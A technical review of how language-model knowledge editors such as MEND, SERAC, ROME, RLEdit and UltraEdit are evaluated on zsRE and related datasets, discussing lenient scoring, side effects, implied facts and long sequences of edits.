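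The version of the paper published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives two different results for the batch of 25 edits. The text gives 96% edit success with less than 1% loss of accuracy, while the table gives 89% and 1.1%. The table is probably right, because the other batch figures in the text, including 67% for 125 edits, agree with it. The 96% may be left over from an earlier draft.

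MEND's drawdown of 0.012 after 125 edits means that BART-base lost roughly one in every 18 of its correct answers, since it answered only about 22% of the questions correctly. Retain accuracy would be needed to show how many of its wrong answers also changed. The drawdown figure may also be noisy. Mitchell's instructions for running five edits at once use only one unrelated question per batch to compute drawdown, so the figure depends on averaging over many batches.

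## How much do high zsRE scores show?

MEND's edit success of 0.98 on BART-base looks nearly perfect, but a much cruder method does slightly better. Mitchell and colleagues tested it in an appendix. The method never changes the model's weights. It stores each new answer with a summary of its question, which is the average of the vectors that the model's last layer produces for the question's tokens. When a new question arrives, the program returns the stored answer if

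‖z − zₑ‖ < ε

Here z is the summary of the new question, zₑ is the stored summary, and ε is the largest distance allowed between them. If the distance is greater, the model answers as usual. Mitchell's group chose ε so that drawdown, the loss of accuracy on other questions, was close to MEND's, and then compared edit success:

| Method | zsRE | Harder version of zsRE | FEVER | Wikitext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
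| MEND | 0.98 | 0.66 | > 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Stored edits | > 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

Storing edits works on zsRE because each question is short and concerns one entity. A rewording of "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?" is much closer to the original than a random question about a soap opera is. A method can therefore score above 0.99 just by telling the two apart, without changing what the model has stored about Mount Andrews.

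The stored edits need a well-chosen distance threshold. Halving it lowered edit success on zsRE to 0.70. Doubling it raised edit success to 1.00 but reduced accuracy on other questions by 22 points, which meant losing almost all of BART-base's correct answers. MEND also did twice as well on the harder version of zsRE, but Mitchell and his co-authors don't explain how they made it harder, so it is hard to tell what MEND was better at.

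Their tests of MEND might also have led a researcher who looked only at the zsRE scores to think that two components mattered little. The first rescales MEND's input vectors, which can differ in size by several orders of magnitude, so that every entry has a mean of zero and a variance of one. Without this step, edit success fell from 0.86 to 0.02 on Wikitext but only from above 0.99 to 0.97 on zsRE. The second is starting the editor from weights that return the gradient unchanged. Starting from random weights instead gave an edit success of 0.27 on Wikitext and 0.94 on zsRE.

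Wikitext isn't necessarily a better test of editing than zsRE, because the edited model has to reproduce an arbitrary ten-token continuation exactly, and the base model was distilGPT-2, not BART-base. zsRE scores also differ more between methods when the base model is larger. On T5-XL, MEND scored 0.88 when it edited the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, but only 0.63 when it edited the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Methods are hard to tell apart mainly on single edits to BART-base, where almost all of them score above 0.9.

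### Near misses and implied facts

Mitchell and colleagues concede that their locality inputs, the unrelated questions used to check for side effects, are too easy. For example, they edited a T5 model with 770 million parameters to answer that Opel makes the Astra. The edited model also named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf, which it had answered correctly before the edit. It still gave the right makers for the Mustang, the Model S and the Wrangler. A random zsRE question will seldom be about another car, so neither the training nor the score penalizes this mistake much.

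A few examples can't show how common such mistakes are, but Hase and colleagues measured something similar. They built a dataset from Wikidata5m, a large collection of facts, and paired each edit with a second question about the same person. For example, if an edit concerned an award someone had received, the second question might ask where that person had studied. Their editor left 63.51% of the answers to random questions unchanged, but only 47.85% of the answers to the second questions.

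Mitchell's group also concede that paraphrases don't test what follows from an edit. A model that has learned that Boris Johnson is the UK prime minister should also answer "no" when asked whether he is a private citizen. An editor can score perfectly on zsRE even if the models it edits get such questions wrong.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) addressed both problems in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* with a dataset called QA-hard. It uses the same zsRE edits but adds questions whose answers follow from them. One edit changes the class of the ship USS Lawrence to "Gearing-class destroyer", and the model must then answer "false" when asked whether the ship was a Paulding-class destroyer. They chose the unrelated questions by using a separate language model to find ones similar in meaning to the edit, such as one about the class of USS Sumner.

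The same paper introduced SERAC, an editor that stores edits outside the base model. A small network predicts whether a new question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a second network answers using that edit; otherwise, the base model answers. Mitchell's group made ten edits at once to a T5 model with 770 million parameters. In each cell of the table, the first figure is edit success and the second is the share of answers to unrelated questions that changed. They also call this share drawdown, although the drawdown they measured for MEND was a loss of accuracy.

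| Method | Ordinary zsRE questions | QA-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.572 / 0.054 | 0.321 / 0.109 |
| MEND | 0.823 / 0.187 | 0.478 / 0.255 |
| Editable Neural Networks | 0.786 / 0.354 | 0.509 / 0.453 |
| Stored edits, matched by distance | 0.944 / 0.051 | 0.515 / 0.132 |
| SERAC | 0.986 / 0.009 | 0.913 / 0.028 |

A method that matches questions by distance can only return a stored answer or leave the question to the unedited model. The questions added in QA-hard always need an answer different from the stored one, so most of the method's 0.515 score there presumably comes from ordinary rewordings. MEND's 0.478 could also have come almost entirely from rewordings. SERAC scored much higher, but its designers also designed the test, so its lead would be more convincing if another group had measured it. MEND's low score is easier to trust because several of SERAC's designers had also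 developed MEND.

Ten MEND edits changed 18.7% of the answers to random, unrelated questions. Measuring only the loss of accuracy would have missed most of this side effect.

### Easy answers

Hase and colleagues found that edits succeeded about three points more often on the edited question when the new answer came from the base model's own ranked list than when it was the true answer. The same was true for paraphrases, where success was 97.03% with answers from the list and 94.45% with true answers. They repeated the experiment with five separately trained base models, and the difference is small but well outside the margin of error.

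Training made a larger difference. KnowledgeEditor had done much worse than well-tuned gradient descent on true corrections, so Hase's group kept its design but changed its training, using true answers as labels and the same number of update steps in training as in testing. This raised its success rate from 84.73% to 94.29%, still below gradient descent. However, it now left 80.48% of other answers unchanged, about six points more than gradient descent. Since retraining the same network added almost ten points to its success rate, a gap of a few points between two methods on zsRE is weak evidence of which has the better design.

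The researchers who developed ROME, an editor that computes a change to a single layer, added a second dataset, CounterFact, to address the problem of easy answers. It contains 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign low probability, so an edit has to do more than promote an answer that was already near the top. Yang, Sun and colleagues later tested six methods on both datasets in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025). With the usual scoring, the average success rate on the edited question was almost the same, 0.956 on zsRE and 0.965 on CounterFact, but on rewordings it was 0.792 on zsRE and only 0.405 on CounterFact.

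### When the model has to finish its own answer

Yang and colleagues mainly studied how researchers score edited models. They made single edits to three models with seven or eight billion parameters, then scored the results in two ways. The usual method uses teacher forcing, checks only as many tokens as the target answer has, and gives partial credit for each matching token. In the stricter method, the model is instructed to answer the question, writes its answer unaided, and stops by itself. GPT-4o-mini then judges whether the answer is right.

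| zsRE edits | Edited question: usual → stricter | Paraphrase: usual → stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all methods and models | 0.956 → 0.438 | 0.792 → 0.400 |
| MEND on Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.967 → 0.288 | 0.949 → 0.244 |
| MEND on Mistral-7b | 0.977 → 0.719 | 0.963 → 0.657 |

MEND's scores on the two models were almost identical under the usual method but 43 points apart under the stricter one, so the usual method did not show a large difference in how well the edits worked.

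Teacher forcing supplies the correct preceding words, so a wrong word can't cause further errors. Cutting the output to the target's length hides whatever the model writes next. If the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model repeats the name over and over, only the first mention is scored, and the model gets full marks. Another edited model correctly wrote "April 1st" but then added that the day ends at noon on April 2nd.

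To separate these effects, Yang's group changed the scoring one step at a time. They tested Llama-3-8b on QAEdit, their own dataset of 19,249 questions from three question-answering collections, so the figures below don't apply directly to zsRE. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, MEMIT extends ROME to several layers, and GRACE and WISE keep edits in added memory. MEND is missing from the table because it didn't work with this model's architecture. In all four columns, the model received the question without an instruction.

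| Method | Usual scoring | Model writes its own answer | GPT-4o-mini judges the answer | Model also decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.202 |
| ROME | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.954 | 0.478 |
| MEMIT | 0.965 | 0.929 | 0.886 | 0.461 |
| GRACE | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.301 |
| WISE | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.700 | 0.046 |

Most of the drop comes from the last step, letting the model end its own output, which lowered every method's score by at least 42 points. Removing teacher forcing lowered the scores of four of the five methods by less than four points. When the prompt included an instruction, removing teacher forcing had a larger effect, between 8 and 38 points. The instruction also helped most of the edited models stop, and FT-M's final score rose from 0.202 to 0.528.

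A model that repeats the right name ten times has, in a sense, learned the new answer, but the judge was told to mark repeated answers as wrong. The stricter scores therefore measure whether the edited model gives a usable answer, not just whether the edit changed its preferred answer. This higher standard is the right one for someone who wants to correct a deployed chatbot.

These problems come from the scoring, not from the data that De Cao and his co-authors released in 2021. Their files contain questions and answers, and researchers can choose how to score a model's responses. Mitchell's code for MEND, for example, gives no partial credit. BART-base and the T5 models had also learned to write short answers to questions, so they were probably less likely to ramble than a general-purpose model. Yang's group didn't test these models, so we can't assume that the original scores were inflated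 by the same amount.

### Long runs of edits

Both original editors made their zsRE edits to a fresh copy of the base model, either one at a time or in a single batch. Someone who maintains a model would more likely edit it again and again. Hase and colleagues tried this with ten zsRE edits in a row and checked all ten at the end:

| Method | Edits that worked (%) | Other answers unchanged (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
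|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 82.71 | 40.49 | −2.38 |
| Editor trained on single edits | 0.10 | 0.05 | −20.98 |
| Editor trained on runs of ten edits | 87.57 | 47.19 | −1.74 |

The editor trained on single edits had been trained only on the model's original weights. Its first edit changed those weights, so its later edits no longer suited the model, and within ten edits the model was useless. Training on runs of edits solved most of this problem, although more than half of the model's other answers still changed.

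MEND has the same weakness. When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 zsRE edits in a row, MEND's success rate was zero on both models they tried, even with the usual, lenient scoring. FT-M did best with Llama-2-7b-chat, at 0.935 with the usual scoring and 0.517 with the stricter method.

More recent hypernetwork editors train for long sequences of edits from the start. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents RLEdit, which builds on MEND's way of splitting up gradients. During training, RLEdit makes a whole sequence of edits before it adjusts the editor. Its loss includes how well earlier edits have survived and a penalty on large weight changes. Li's group describe this as reinforcement learning, with the negative of the loss as the reward, but the basic idea is close to what Hase's group had done with sequences of ten edits.

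RLEdit was tested on 8,000 zsRE edits, applied in 400 batches of 20, with success measured only after the last batch. On Llama-3-8B, RLEdit succeeded on 89.42% of the edited questions and 87.32% of the paraphrases, while MEND scored zero on both. Retraining MEND's editor as the model changed didn't help. AlphaEdit, which calculates each change directly without training an editor, came close to RLEdit with 86.83% and 81.48%. On Mistral-7B, however, AlphaEdit scored zero and RLEdit 71.12% on the edited questions. Under these conditions, zsRE clearly separates methods, even though the questions are no harder than before.

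Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, went further, with 20,000 zsRE edits in batches of 100. UltraEdit uses the same kind of information as MEND, a layer's input and the gradient at its output, but calculates the change with a formula instead of a trained network. The figures are percentages:

| Model and method | Edited question | Paraphrase | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RLEdit | 91.34 | 89.68 | 41.94 |
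| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraEdit | 90.07 | 87.36 | 49.51 |
| Mistral-7B, RLEdit | 72.57 | 68.87 | 23.17 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraEdit | 85.30 | 80.80 | 47.38 |

RLEdit was slightly better at editing Llama-3, but UltraEdit was clearly better at editing Mistral and did better on unrelated questions with both models. The paper's table has no row for the unedited models, so it is hard to tell how much editing contributed to the low scores on unrelated questions. Gu's group continued to 100,000 zsRE edits with UltraEdit only, and its success on Llama-3 fell only to 87.80%. Few older editing datasets are large enough for such a test. CounterFact, for example, has fewer than 22,000 statements.

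Gu and colleagues used exact match as their main measure, following the RLEdit and AlphaEdit papers. Exact match gives no partial credit, but it still misses anything the model writes after the target if the program cuts the output to the target's length. They also ran the stricter evaluation from Yang's group, in which a language model judges the answers, and report that UltraEdit kept its lead in nearly every setting. They ran this evaluation only on zsRE because of the cost of the judge.
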